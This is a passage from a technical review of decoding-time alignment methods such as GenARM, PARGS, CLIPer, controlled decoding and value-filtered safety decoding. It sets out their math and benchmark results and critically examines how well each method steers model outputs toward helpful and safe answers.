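| "Honestly," then a compliment | 0.005 | 0.45 | 0.015 | 0.042 |
| "Thanks," then one neutral ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.411 | 0.25 |
| "Thanks," then another neutral ending | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.411 | 0.25 |

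The scorer gives "Honestly," half of its probability because of the compliment, which the base model almost never writes. The program therefore doesn't steer away from "Honestly," and by the next token it is too late. Insults fall from 49.5 to 45.8 percent of texts, when they should fall to 16.3 percent. A preference probability avoids this mistake because it is based on how the base model would finish the text, while the scorer's distribution is based on how the scorer itself would finish it. Xu and colleagues didn't measure the size of this effect in real models, but it should be smaller when the scorer and the base model would continue a text similarly.

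But because GenARM trains its scorer without the base model, the scorer can steer any model with the same vocabulary, including one much larger than itself. DPO also trains on pairs of answers, but it defines the reward relative to one particular base model.

### GenARM's tests

The main test used 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of responses compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both the base model and the scorer were versions of LLaMA-7B, and GPT-4 compared the answers.

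| GenARM against | GenARM preferred | Tie | Other preferred | Other method's time for 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 7.7 s |
| Transfer-Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% | 130.5 s |
| CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 87.1 s |
| DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | – |

GenARM took 7.3 seconds. Transfer-Q generates 20 more tokens after each of 10 candidates before scoring them, and CARDS generates short segments until one gets a high enough score from the reward model. With only 300 prompts, the three-point lead over DPO could easily be due to chance, which suggests that GenARM matched fine-tuning on the same data.

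In the second test, a scorer with 7 billion parameters steered Tulu 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The test compared them with DPO versions of the same models, which require fine-tuning at every size. GenARM did better than DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly as well at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it achieved more than 70 percent of DPO's improvement over the unsteered model. This improvement is the increase in how often GPT-4-style judging preferred a model's answers to the smallest model's on 805 prompts.

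ARGS needed a much weaker setting here because its usual one produced gibberish. Unreliable scores for unfinished answers would explain this, since these answers were longer.

Drawing 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward was a stronger baseline. GenARM beat it in direct comparisons while using a sixteenth as much base-model computation. But the order reversed when each method's answers were compared with GPT-4's and the scores were corrected for length. Picking from 16 answers then scored higher than both GenARM and the fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the shorter answers this method selects, which the length correction favors.

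Separate scorers can also represent separate preferences. The program raises each scorer's distribution to a power set by that scorer's weight and multiplies the distributions together, so a user can shift the balance between, for example, helpfulness and harmlessness without retraining. One test prompt was a request for instructions on posting a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model fine-tuned only for helpfulness explained how, and one fine-tuned only for harmlessness refused. GenARM with equal weights advised against it and suggested a parody account. Someone still has to choose these weights by hand, whereas *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) derives the balance between reward and safety cost from a safety constraint.

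### Rewards for unfinished answers

PARGS, a method from Rashid and colleagues, repairs ARGS more directly by also training the reward model on unfinished answers. If answer A beat answer B, then the first five tokens of A count as beating the first five tokens of B, and likewise for other lengths. With enough data, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the chance that an answer starting with the first beats an answer starting with the second. Like FUDGE, PARGS forecasts how an unfinished answer will turn out, but it forecasts success in a comparison, and for answers drawn from the dataset rather than from the base model.

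PARGS worked well when GPT-2 Large summarized Reddit posts. The average reward was −0.11 without steering, 1.57 with ARGS and 2.36 with PARGS, close to the 2.41 for a model fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. GPT-4 preferred the PARGS summaries to the ARGS ones 73 percent of the time.

When Llama-2-7B generated conversational replies with a scorer about a twentieth of its size, PARGS's gain over ARGS almost disappeared. PARGS had an average reward of −0.88 and ARGS −0.97, with standard errors of nearly 0.2. Picking the best of ten finished answers gave an average reward of 0.17, and GPT-4 preferred this method to PARGS by 53 to 36 percent. GPT-4 also preferred DPO to PARGS, by 59 to 27 percent.

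PARGS also has no single target distribution. Rashid and colleagues show that its token probabilities are proportional to a ratio of probabilities from two different tuned models, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes one token shorter. The intermediate scores therefore don't cancel as they do with an exact h.

### Should a prefix get credit for its best ending?

In 2025, Rashid and colleagues criticized their own method, PARGS, because it can rank a prefix that can lead to the best answer below one that can't. For example, one prefix might begin the best answer in the dataset and two poor ones, while another begins a middling answer that loses to the best but beats both poor ones. The first prefix wins only one of its three comparisons, so PARGS ranks it below the second.

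Rashid and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that score a prefix by its average reward under the base model. They argue that the score shouldn't depend on how the base model tends to continue a prefix, because steering is supposed to improve that. In their example, the base model continues prefix A to an answer with reward 6 or −6, with equal probability, and always continues prefix B to an answer with reward 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so these methods score B higher. FaRMA, their one-pass scorer described earlier, instead gives a prefix the reward of its best possible ending, so A gets 6 and B gets 4.

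Their example does show a fault in RAD-V, which averages rewards, while the exact rule for tilting whole texts averages exp(reward). At a strength of 1, the logarithm of that average is about 5.3 for A, so the exact rule also ranks A first.

But the exact rule accounts for how rarely the base model writes the good ending, and FaRMA does not. If the base model wrote A's good ending only once in a million times, FaRMA would still give A a score of 6. Even with correct steering at the next step, about 86 percent of the texts that continued from A would get the bad ending. Scoring by the best ending therefore suits a program that searches for a single excellent answer, but it gives the wrong forecast for a program that samples.

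FaRMA's training alternates between two losses. The first is the Bradley–Terry loss on complete answers. The second makes the score of each prefix match the highest score among all its possible next tokens:

L = ½ × [score(s) − max over v of score(sv)]²

FaRMA finds this maximum in one pass because, like RAD-Q, it scores the whole vocabulary at once. But most of these scores have never had a label, and taking the maximum favors tokens that the network overrates. The proof that FaRMA ranks the best prefix highest avoids this problem by assuming unlimited data.

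On 50 conversations with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, FaRMA's results were less clear than on the Reddit summaries:

| Method | Average reward | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.18 | 2 |
| ARGS | 1.41 | 26 |
| PARGS | 1.63 | 31 |
| FaRMA, half-size scorer | 1.41 | 3 |
| FaRMA | 1.80 | 5 |
| CARDS | 1.92 | 20 |
| DPO | 1.73 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.92 | 2 |

The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.22, so the order of the top few methods could easily be due to chance, but the time saving is clear. FaRMA's answers were also more varied than those from CARDS. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten answers to the same prompt overlapped by 0.86 for CARDS, 0.24 for FaRMA and 0.29 for the unsteered model.

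### CLIPer: one table for six styles

GenARM needs a separate scorer for each preference. *CLIPer* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trains a single classifier for six styles: elementary level, PhD level, concise, verbose, playful and harsh. The classifier has 160 million parameters and steers Tulu-7B, which is more than 40 times as large.

The researchers instructed Tulu-7B to write 16 answers to each prompt in each style, and a reward model picked the best of the 16. They then trained the classifier to predict a chosen answer's style from every prefix of that answer. In one pass, the classifier outputs a table with a row for each vocabulary token and a column for each style. The program raises the column for the user's style to a power and multiplies it by the base distribution. For several styles, it multiplies several columns, which assumes that the styles are independent.

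Each row of the table sums to 1 across the styles. An entry therefore gives the probability that the text belongs to this style *rather than the other five*. It doesn't give the probability that a reader would find the text concise, say, or good. With three styles and invented numbers, suppose readers would judge the finished texts like this:

| Next token | Concise | Playful | Harsh | Concise, after rescaling the row |
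|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Regarding | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Thing | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.83 |

For a user who wants concise answers, "Sure" is the best choice by far, but after rescaling it has the lowest score because texts that start with it are as likely to be playful as concise. "Thing" nearly always leads to text that fails in every style, but it has the highest score because it fails slightly less at being concise. Only the base model's low probability for such a token keeps it out of the text. Adding a seventh style would also change the scores of the other six.

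The same constraint conflicts with multiplying columns. If a row sums to 1, a text that is both concise and playful can't have a probability of 0.9 for each; the most it can have is 0.5 for each. Su and colleagues support the independence assumption by showing that a reward model's scores for different styles are mostly uncorrelated, apart from opposites such as concise and verbose. But even if the styles are independent, the classifier's probabilities for them aren't, because a higher probability for one leaves less for the others in the row.

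The classifier recognizes the styles only moderately well. Its accuracy was lowest on playful texts, at a little over 50 percent, compared with 17 percent for guessing. A version with a billion parameters was no better.

### Is it better than asking?

GPT-4o-mini and the reward model that had picked the training data compared the answers. The table shows how often they chose CLIPer's answers, averaged over two sets of questions. The fine-tuned baseline was a model trained for the style being tested or, for combinations of styles, a model made by averaging the weights of several such models.

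| CLIPer against | One style | Two styles | Three styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered model | 83.4% | 72.5% | 82.7% |
| Fine-tuned models, both judges | 58.0% | 57.3% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned models, reward model only | 75.0% | 68.1% | 80.3% |
| Fine-tuned models, GPT-4o-mini only | 41.0% | 46.6% | 56.5% |
| Asking for the style in the prompt | 53.0% | 50.5% | 53.2% |

The two judges behind the 58 percent disagree. CLIPer wins easily according to the reward model whose choices it was trained on, but loses according to GPT-4o-mini. Su and colleagues point out that the fine-tuned models learned from GPT-4's preferences, so each judge seems to favor the system that learned from a similar source. When the style was harsh, even the reward model scored the fine-tuned model higher about three times in four.

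With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, CLIPer does better against the fine-tuned models as the number of styles grows. Su and colleagues conclude that CLIPer handles combinations of styles better. But it shows no such trend against prompting, which suggests that the fine-tuned baseline gets worse as more models' weights are averaged.

The comparison with prompting matters most in practice, because prompting needs no classifier, training data or access to token probabilities. Judging by the figures, each set has about 50 questions per style, which makes 600 comparisons in all. Chance alone could move the average by about two points, so 53 percent is hard to tell from a tie. For two and three styles, the reported results also use a different steering strength for each judge. With other strengths from the same range, GPT-4o-mini's figure for three styles on one set of questions falls as low as 46 percent.

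A test of different steering strengths raises a further doubt. On a separate set of questions, CLIPer's win rate against prompting was 51.6 percent at a strength of 0.05, 53.5 percent at 0.8 and 51.2 percent at 1. At 0.05, a token that the classifier rates at 0.9 gains only 12 percent on one that it rates at 0.1, whereas at 0.8 it gains a factor of nearly six. The output at 0.05 should therefore be close to the unsteered model's, which ought to lose clearly to prompting. The result would make sense if the steered model's prompt also asked for the style, although Su and colleagues describe its input only as the user's prompt. In that case, the 83 percent would mostly measure the effect of asking for the style, and the 53 percent would measure what the classifier adds to it.

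CLIPer did better when people judged it. Six PhD students compared its answers to 50 questions with the prompted model's answers, all of which were supposed to be elementary, playful and concise. They preferred CLIPer's 65 percent of the time overall, but two students chose them 86 and 90 percent of the time, while the other four averaged only 54 percent.

Su and colleagues argue that prompting can't help when a preference is hard to put into words and shows only in examples of what a user likes. This is the best argument for a learned scorer, but their experiments don't test it, because each of the six styles can be described in one sentence. A learned scorer may also have an advantage in long conversations. The Japanese chatbot that used FUDGE stayed at the requested level while a prompted one drifted, but CLIPer's tests use only single answers.

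### ProSocialAlign: five objectives at once (2025)

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) apply GenARM's rule in *ProSocialAlign* to questions where a flat refusal could do harm, such as those from someone thinking about suicide. They want answers that are safe and also empathetic, sensitive, non-judgmental, truthful and helpful. The right balance varies, so for each kind of question they give the last five qualities weights that add up to 1. Truthfulness, for instance, gets 0.42 for misinformation and 0.29 for harassment.

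The researchers first fine-tune a copy of the base model on harmful answers, find the weights that changed most and move the original model's weights in the opposite direction. A scorer then steers the altered model token by token. It follows the design of *PARM* (2025), in which one network takes the preference weights as an input, so five objectives need only one scorer.

Training one network on five objectives can pull it in opposite directions. At each step, Banerjee and colleagues compute a separate gradient for each objective, which is the direction in which the network should change. If two gradients conflict, they remove the conflicting part. For example, suppose a network has two weights and the gradients are (2, 1) and (−1, 1). Following the first would partly undo the second, so they replace the first with (1.5, 1.5), which neither helps nor hinders the second objective.

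The training set has about 23,500 prompts with two safe answers each. The researchers used other models both to label the better answer on each objective and to grade the results. On their own test of 1,400 prompts, the weighted score for Llama-3-8B was 0.829, compared with 0.693 when the prompt contained the five weights. For Mistral-7B, the scores were 0.724 and 0.625.

Human judges showed a much clearer preference. Out of 100 prompts, a majority of five annotators preferred the full method's answer on 87, a simpler scorer's on 10 and the prompted model's on 3. CLIPer nearly tied with prompting, but the two comparisons prompted the model differently. A model can follow an instruction such as "concise", while a truthfulness of 0.33 is hard to interpret. A written instruction to be honest, warm and practical would have been a fairer comparison.

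The improvement may not come from removing the conflicts between gradients. The simpler scorer adds up the five losses, but it also steers the original model instead of the altered one, so comparing it with the full method doesn't isolate the effect of removing the conflicts. Another variant, which combines the gradients by their main directions, scored higher than the full method on three of five test sets with Mistral.

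The safety results depend on the base model. Llama-3 gave almost no unsafe answers to begin with, but Mistral gave many. The table shows how Mistral's share of unsafe answers fell on three sets of harmful prompts.

| Prompts | Mistral with weights in the prompt | Altered weights only | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEx-PHI | 50% | 39% | 31% |
| NicheHazardQA | 28% | 16% | 10% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 18% | 15% | 10% |

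Both stages helped, and scores on general tests such as MMLU barely changed. Neither stage can rule out harmful text, however, and nearly a third of Mistral's answers to the HEx-PHI prompts were still unsafe. Banerjee and colleagues nonetheless describe the first stage as a hard constraint that removes harmful continuations before the scorer chooses among the safe ones.

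## Controlled decoding and value-filtered decoding (2023–2026): safety at decoding time

A safety scorer that reweights every token also changes answers that were already fine. Most chatbot answers are safe, so this side effect can matter as much as the harm the scorer prevents. Controlled decoding, which Google researchers introduced in 2023, limits the change by penalizing moves away from the base distribution. Value-filtered decoding, from May 2026, keeps the relative probabilities unchanged unless a token looks dangerous.

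### Reward minus drift

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) keeps the base model frozen and trains a separate prefix scorer. The reward for a finished text can be any number. Let A(v|s) be the average reward if token v follows prefix s and the base model writes the rest. If the reward is a yes-or-no label, A is the preference probability h.

At each step, the program looks for a new distribution π that earns a high average reward but stays close to the base distribution p:

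J(π) = λ Σ π(v) A(v|s) − KL(π‖p)

The number λ sets how much the reward counts against the drift. To find the best π, define the exponential tilt

t(v|s) = p(v|s) exp(λ A(v|s)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives λA = log t − log p + log Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

J(π) = log Z − KL(π‖t)

Only the divergence depends on π, so the best choice is π = t. Mudgal and colleagues apply this argument one token at a time, whereas Korbak and colleagues apply it to whole texts.

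The one-token version is easier to compute, but like RAD-V it averages rewards, so it can undervalue a token that leads to a mixture of very good and very bad endings. Zhou and colleagues construct a case in which, as the tilting gets stronger, the model settles on an ending whose reward is not the highest. The base model can also be far less likely to produce that ending than the best one, so the text moves further from the base model and still gets a lower reward.

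In the helpfulness and harmlessness test, the reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that the answer is good. With λ = 1, each token's weight is the geometric mean of that probability over the possible endings, whereas the product rule would use the ordinary mean. If two equally likely endings score 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3, so a log reward penalises risky prefixes more heavily.

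Mudgal and colleagues train the scorer in two ways. CD-FUDGE trains it as FUDGE does, on texts from the base model, but with a squared-error loss. They prove that the average gradient is the same as if the scorer had trained on the exact average reward for each prefix. CD-Q instead trains the score of each prefix to match the scorer's average score over all possible next tokens, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and uses the real reward only at the end of the text. NADO's consistency penalty enforces the same recursion. CD-Q can learn from existing texts by other writers, though it still needs the base model's probabilities to compute the averages.

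### Choosing tokens or blocks

The token-wise version applies the tilt at every step. In the block-wise version, the base model writes K continuations of M tokens each, the program keeps the one with the highest prefix score, and the process repeats. Best-of-K, a common baseline, generates K complete answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

The tests used PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model. The first test rewarded long answers, because length can be measured without a judge. Block-wise CD-Q with K = 6 achieved about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-K with K = 50. A formula for the divergence helps explain this. Picking the best of K drafts causes a divergence of at most log K − (K−1)/K, which is 2.93 for K = 50 and 0.96 for K = 6. If an answer has three blocks, picking the best of six drafts for each block raises the limit to 3 × 0.96 = 2.88. The program generates only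 as much text as six full answers but chooses among 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible paths.

Block-wise selection also lets a user start reading after the first block, while best-of-K has to finish every draft first.

The results were weaker for helpfulness and harmlessness, which are much harder to score. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the answers. Token-wise control improved little on the other methods, including fine-tuning. Block-wise control improved on them substantially but didn't match best-of-K. Larger blocks generally gave a better trade-off, up to the longest size tested, 32 tokens. The scorers' accuracy probably explains part of these results. On held-out pairs of answers, the original reward model picked the one that people preferred 70.9 percent of the time, while both prefix scorers did so only about 63 percent of the time. Two tokens usually differ less in true value than two blocks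 do, so an error of the same size is more likely to reverse a comparison between tokens.

The scorer also worked with larger PaLM 2 models that it hadn't trained on, where it performed about as well as best-of-K. This would be useful for a company that often replaces its base model. When combined with a DPO-tuned model, the scorer gave about the same trade-off with K = 8 drafts as it did with K = 32 without DPO.

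In one test, steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made the answers longer, which the reward was not meant to do. Mudgal and colleagues could cancel the extra length with a second, negative reward for length, but the answers then won fewer comparisons.

### The objection to reweighting every step

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by this kind of side effect. It calls an intervention unnecessary if the base model's own answer would have been safe. Changing a safe answer can make it less helpful, less fluent or different in style without making it safer, and a safety scorer doesn't measure any of these changes.

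They also object that the exponential magnifies scoring errors. At λ = 10, an estimate that is 0.1 too high multiplies a token's weight by 2.7. This magnification happens at every step, whether or not the prefix is close to a harmful ending.

The first objection applies to the token-wise tilt and to the product rule with a learned estimate of h. It would not apply to the product rule with an exact h, because that rule keeps the relative frequencies of safe texts unchanged.

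### Blocking only the dangerous tokens

Einbinder and colleagues replace the tilt with a threshold c. Tokens whose preference probability is at least c keep their base probabilities, apart from rescaling, and all others get zero:

q(v|s) = p(v|s) / Z if h(v|s) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total base probability of the tokens that pass. Among all distributions that assign zero probability to every token below c, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base distribution.

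In the politeness example, h is 0.1 for "silly", 0.8 for "fair" and 0.9 for "excellent". A threshold of 0.5 removes "silly" and gives "fair" 75 percent and "excellent" 25 percent, keeping their three-to-one ratio. If the three values were 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00, the filter would change nothing.

The program scores only the tokens it samples rather than the whole vocabulary. It draws one token from the base distribution and keeps it if its estimate is at least c. If not, it draws up to 39 more and keeps the first one that passes. If all 40 fail, it uses the one with the highest estimate. The answer can therefore match the base model's word for word until the first rejection.

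But although the filter leaves individual safe answers unchanged, it doesn't preserve their relative frequencies as the product rule does. In the grammar example with only two valid texts, "a" and "ba", "ba" should make up 6.25 percent of the output, but no threshold gives that share. The value of h is 0.1 when the first token is "a" and 0.01 when it is "b". With any threshold up to 0.01, the filter allows both first tokens, and "ba" makes up 40 percent of the output. With a threshold between 0.01 and 0.1, it blocks "b", so "ba" never appears.

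### Why safety can't fall

The first guarantee is that, with exact values, the filter never lowers the chance of a safe answer. Einbinder and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the last token, but the sampling procedure also suggests a shorter argument. The program keeps the first token it draws if that token passes the threshold. Otherwise, it keeps either a token above the threshold or the best of the draws, and neither has a lower value than the first. The first draw has the value V(s) on average, because V(s) is the average of h under the base distribution. Each step therefore leaves the expected value the same or raises it, and the value at the end of the text is the label.

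This argument covers the fallback too. The published theorem assumes that at least one token always passes.

Exact values would guarantee much more. After the last token, the value is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for an unsafe one, so any threshold c above zero blocks every token that would complete an unsafe answer. If a prefix has a value of at least c, the average value over its next tokens is also at least c, so at least one of them passes. Unsafe answers would appear only when the program ran out of draws. In practice, about 5 percent or more of the filtered answers were still unsafe in most tests, and most of these must come from errors in the estimated values.

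### How many safe answers the filter disturbs

The second guarantee limits unnecessary interventions. If V₀ is the base model's chance of a safe answer to a prompt, then

share of safe answers disturbed ≤ c/(1−c) × (1−V₀)/V₀

If the base model answers a prompt safely 90 percent of the time, then out of 1,000 answers, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. With a threshold of 0.1, an answer has less than a one in ten chance of ending safely when its value first falls below the threshold. The answers that fall below it therefore include at least nine unsafe ones for every safe one. Since only 100 answers are unsafe, at most about 11 of the 900 safe answers, or 1.2 percent, can fall below the threshold.

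Einbinder and colleagues reach the same bound with Ville's inequality, a result about how often a fair game can produce a large win.

The bound is weaker for riskier prompts. With the same threshold, it is 11 percent if half the answers are safe, and it provides no guarantee if only a tenth are. Over a whole set of prompts, the second factor becomes the overall ratio of unsafe to safe answers.

### Replacing exact values with calibration

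Both arguments assume that the filter uses the true chance of a safe ending. If a learned scorer gives a prefix 0.05 when the true chance is 0.9, the filter will disturb many safe answers and the bound will no longer hold.

The scorer in these tests is a three-layer network that takes the base model's hidden state as input. It separates safe from unsafe answers well, with an area under the ROC curve of about 0.95, but its scores are inaccurate as probabilities. They differed from the observed rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset and the position in the answer. The training loss probably contributes to this error by giving unsafe examples more than twice the weight of safe ones. For a prefix that ends safely 90 percent of the time, that weighting alone would reduce the score that minimizes the loss from 0.90 to 0.79.

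Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold c using held-out answers. The base model answers 1,000 new prompts, and the program keeps only the safe answers. For each one, it records the lowest score at any token, since the filter would disturb the answer if that score were below c. It then picks the highest c that disturbs at most a chosen share α of these answers, with a small allowance for sampling error. With 860 safe answers and α = 0.05, at most 42 may have a lowest score below c.

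This method, conformal risk control, guarantees that the filter disturbs a new safe answer with probability at most α for any scorer, even one that returns random numbers. The new answers must come from the same kind of prompts and the same base model as the held-out ones. The guarantee may not hold for people who try to trick a chatbot into unsafe answers, because they send different prompts. It also doesn't limit how many unsafe answers the filter misses.

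### Harmlessness on three datasets

Einbinder and colleagues tested models with up to about 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. The table gives the share of harmless answers on three sets of prompts. For the noise columns, they added random errors to the scores, with a standard deviation twice as large as the scores' variation within an answer.

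| Prompts | Unsteered | Controlled decoding | With noise | Filter | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 89.0% | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 87.0% | 92.5% | 89.5% |

The standard errors are around two percentage points, so only the difference on PKU-SafeRLHF is clearly larger than chance.

The settings also favoured the filter. Controlled decoding used λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five strengths Einbinder and colleagues tried. At that strength, the tilt can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22 percent. The filter used α = 0.45, 0.85 and 0.65 on the three datasets, so it was allowed to disturb about half of the safe answers or more. The researchers chose these settings to match an estimate of the threshold each method implied, but the two methods did not steer equally hard.

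Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both labelled the scorer's training data and judged the results, so the scorer may have learned the judge's mistakes along with its standards. The judge was instructed to mark an answer unsafe if it contained a slur, even one quoted as an example of what not to say. Einbinder and colleagues agreed with its verdict on 256 of 280 answers, after revising its instructions to improve agreement. The 9 percent disagreement rate is large compared with most of the differences in the table, although the same judge graded every method.

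### The price in changed answers

For each value of α, the table shows how many answers stayed identical to the base model's and how many the judge called harmless and helpful.

| α | HH-RLHF: unchanged | Harmless | Helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged | Harmless | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 85% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 69% | 85.5% | 55.5% |
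| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 48% | 90.0% | 56.0% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 92.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 15% | 95.0% | 47.0% |

At α = 0.05, the setting that best protects safe answers, the filter brought no measurable gain in safety, even though it changed most of the unsafe answers. On HH-RLHF, 17 percent of all answers changed. If 5 percent of the safe answers changed, as the calibration intends, they account for about 4 of those 17 points. The other 13 points must then come from the unsafe answers, which made up 16 percent of the total, so the filter changed roughly four-fifths of them. The replacements were usually unsafe as well. The base model can often produce the same content with different tokens, and a low threshold blocks only the tokens that the scorer rates as most dangerous.

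A substantial gain in safety required changing more than half of the answers, far more than the exact-value bound of 1.2 percent in the earlier example. A better scorer would narrow this gap.

The judge's definition of "helpful" makes the loss of helpfulness look worse than it is. The judge counted an answer as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if that was help with a crime, and counted refusals and safe alternatives as unhelpful. Many of the prompts ask for something harmful, so some of the drop in helpfulness is intended.

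Einbinder and colleagues also compared the filter with controlled decoding, ARGS and a token-by-token version of CARDS over a range of strengths, all with the same scorer. For a given level of safety, the filter's answers were closest in meaning to the base model's on all three datasets. Its trade-off between safety and helpfulness was about as good as the others' or better on two datasets, and no better on PKU-SafeRLHF. On prompts where the base model's answer was already safe, the other methods made some answers worse, but the filter did not do so significantly.

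Part of the filter's advantage in similarity may come from how the programs draw tokens. The filter keeps the base model's first draw whenever it passes. Controlled decoding collects 40 candidates and draws again from those, so its answers would differ from the base model's even with no tilt. The other methods changed every answer, but two ordinary samples from the same model would rarely be identical. Comparing each method with a second unsteered sample would have separated the effect of redrawing tokens from the effect of steering.

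The filter made some answers worse. When a user asked how to manipulate people emotionally, the base model warned against it and pointed to the damage it causes. The filter changed the wording partway through a sentence, and the new answer went on to list manipulative tactics. The safety guarantee applies to averages over exact values, so it doesn't rule out individual cases like this.

Stronger filtering was also slower, because the program rejected more draws. On HH-RLHF, speed fell from 69 tokens per second at α = 0.05 to 45 at α = 0.85. The fallback rate was about 70 percent at α = 0.85 and at most 10 percent at the other settings.

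### Is the filter more robust to errors?

The filter was ahead of controlled decoding in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level, which Einbinder and colleagues take as evidence of robustness. But the filter started ahead, and as noise increased it lost more than controlled decoding on two of the three datasets. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 points at the highest noise level, while controlled decoding lost none.

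Their own theory predicts that noise will hardly affect a weak tilt. They prove that if no score is wrong by more than η, the errors can move at most tanh(λη/2) of the probability between tokens. With η = 0.1, the bound is 1 percent at λ = 0.2 and 46 percent at λ = 10, so a test at λ = 0.2 can't show the weakness they describe.

A scoring error affects the filter only if it moves a token across the threshold, but then the effect can be large. Suppose the scorer in the politeness example gives "fair" a score of 0.7 instead of 0.8. With c = 0.5, nothing changes, but with c = 0.75, the probability of "fair" drops from 75 percent to zero, leaving only "excellent". Under a tilt of strength 2, the same error would lower "fair" only from 53 to 48 percent. The filter is therefore more robust than the tilt when most tokens are clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and less robust when many lie near the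 threshold.

### Steering only where the model is uncertain

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, published in February, reduce the number of interventions in a different way. Their program measures the entropy of the base distribution at each step,

H(s) = −Σ p(v|s) log p(v|s)

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program scores the 10 most likely tokens and applies the exponential tilt. Otherwise it draws from the base model as usual. The idea is that an answer's direction depends on a few open choices, while most tokens merely complete a phrase.

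Hu and colleagues compared using entropy to choose which steps to steer with choosing them at random, by position in the answer, or by how far back the model's attention reaches. Entropy worked best overall. Steering the first few tokens did nearly as well on harmful prompts, where many of the uncertain steps come early, but did worse on ordinary requests. The best results usually came from steering between 20 and 80 percent of tokens.

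GPT-4o rated the answers to 100 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 to 10, based on both harmlessness and general quality. The unsteered models had no training as assistants. The "assistant version" is the developer's own fine-tuned model.

| Model | Unsteered | Assistant version | Steering every token | Steering selected tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
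| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |

Steering only selected tokens did about as well on safety as steering all of them. It did slightly better on ordinary requests with all three models, by 0.51 points with Qwen3-4B and by 0.08 and 0.16 with the others. The clearer benefit is that it takes less computation. Scoring 10 candidates at every step with a scorer as large as the base model takes about ten extra passes per token, and steering a fifth of the steps reduces this to about two. The program still has to keep both models in memory.

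However, entropy measures uncertainty, and a model can be certain about a harmful answer. The best threshold was about 1.0, so the program would not steer in the politeness example, where the entropy is 0.90. Yet "silly" has a base probability of 60 percent there and usually leads to an impolite text. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later. They also give no bound on how many safe answers their method disturbs.

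Einbinder and colleagues' filter checks every token, so it can detect danger at such a step, but it may not find an alternative. If the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 99 percent after a harmful request, all 40 draws will be "Sure" about two times in three, and the fallback must then use "Sure".

Hu and colleagues also train their scorer differently, requiring only that its scores average to the reward over the whole answer. The usual training, as in FUDGE and controlled decoding, makes the score of every prefix predict the final reward. With steering at every token, switching from the usual training to theirs raised Qwen3-1.7B's reward on harmful prompts from 12.99 to 16.25. The unsteered model's reward was −6.47. The new scores vary more from token to token, so the same λ steers the model more strongly, which may account for some of the gain.

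They also inserted the phrase "Banana elephant purple." into the middle of answers. For Qwen3-1.7B, the scores on those words were 4.7 to 4.8 standard deviations below the rest with the new training, and about 1.3 below with the usual training. This shows that the scorer detects local faults. But a forecast of the finished answer should stay low after the phrase, because the phrase is still in the answer, so the new scores seem closer to a rating of each passage than to a preference probability.

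Lin and Zhang (2026) also use entropy to decide when to intervene. At uncertain steps, their method steers with the gradient of a reward. They aim to avoid the many samples that best-of-K needs and to make the result less dependent on flaws in the reward model.

### Use in deployed models

A web search for production use in 2025 and 2026 found no report of a deployed chatbot or frontier model using controlled decoding, value-filtered decoding or a similar method. It returned only research papers. One of them, *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis), combines a reward model with drafts from a small language model and tests the result on mathematics and science questions. The search did not cover news reports or system cards, the documents that developers publish about the safety of new models. Companies also don't describe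 everything that happens between a model and its users, so these methods may be in use without a public record.

Mudgal and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, mention production only to explain why they want a scorer that still works when the base model changes. Einbinder and colleagues have released a version of their filter for vLLM, widely used open-source software for running language models. An operator with access to a model's weights could therefore try the filter without writing a new decoding program, but would still have to train a scorer and collect safe answers for calibration.
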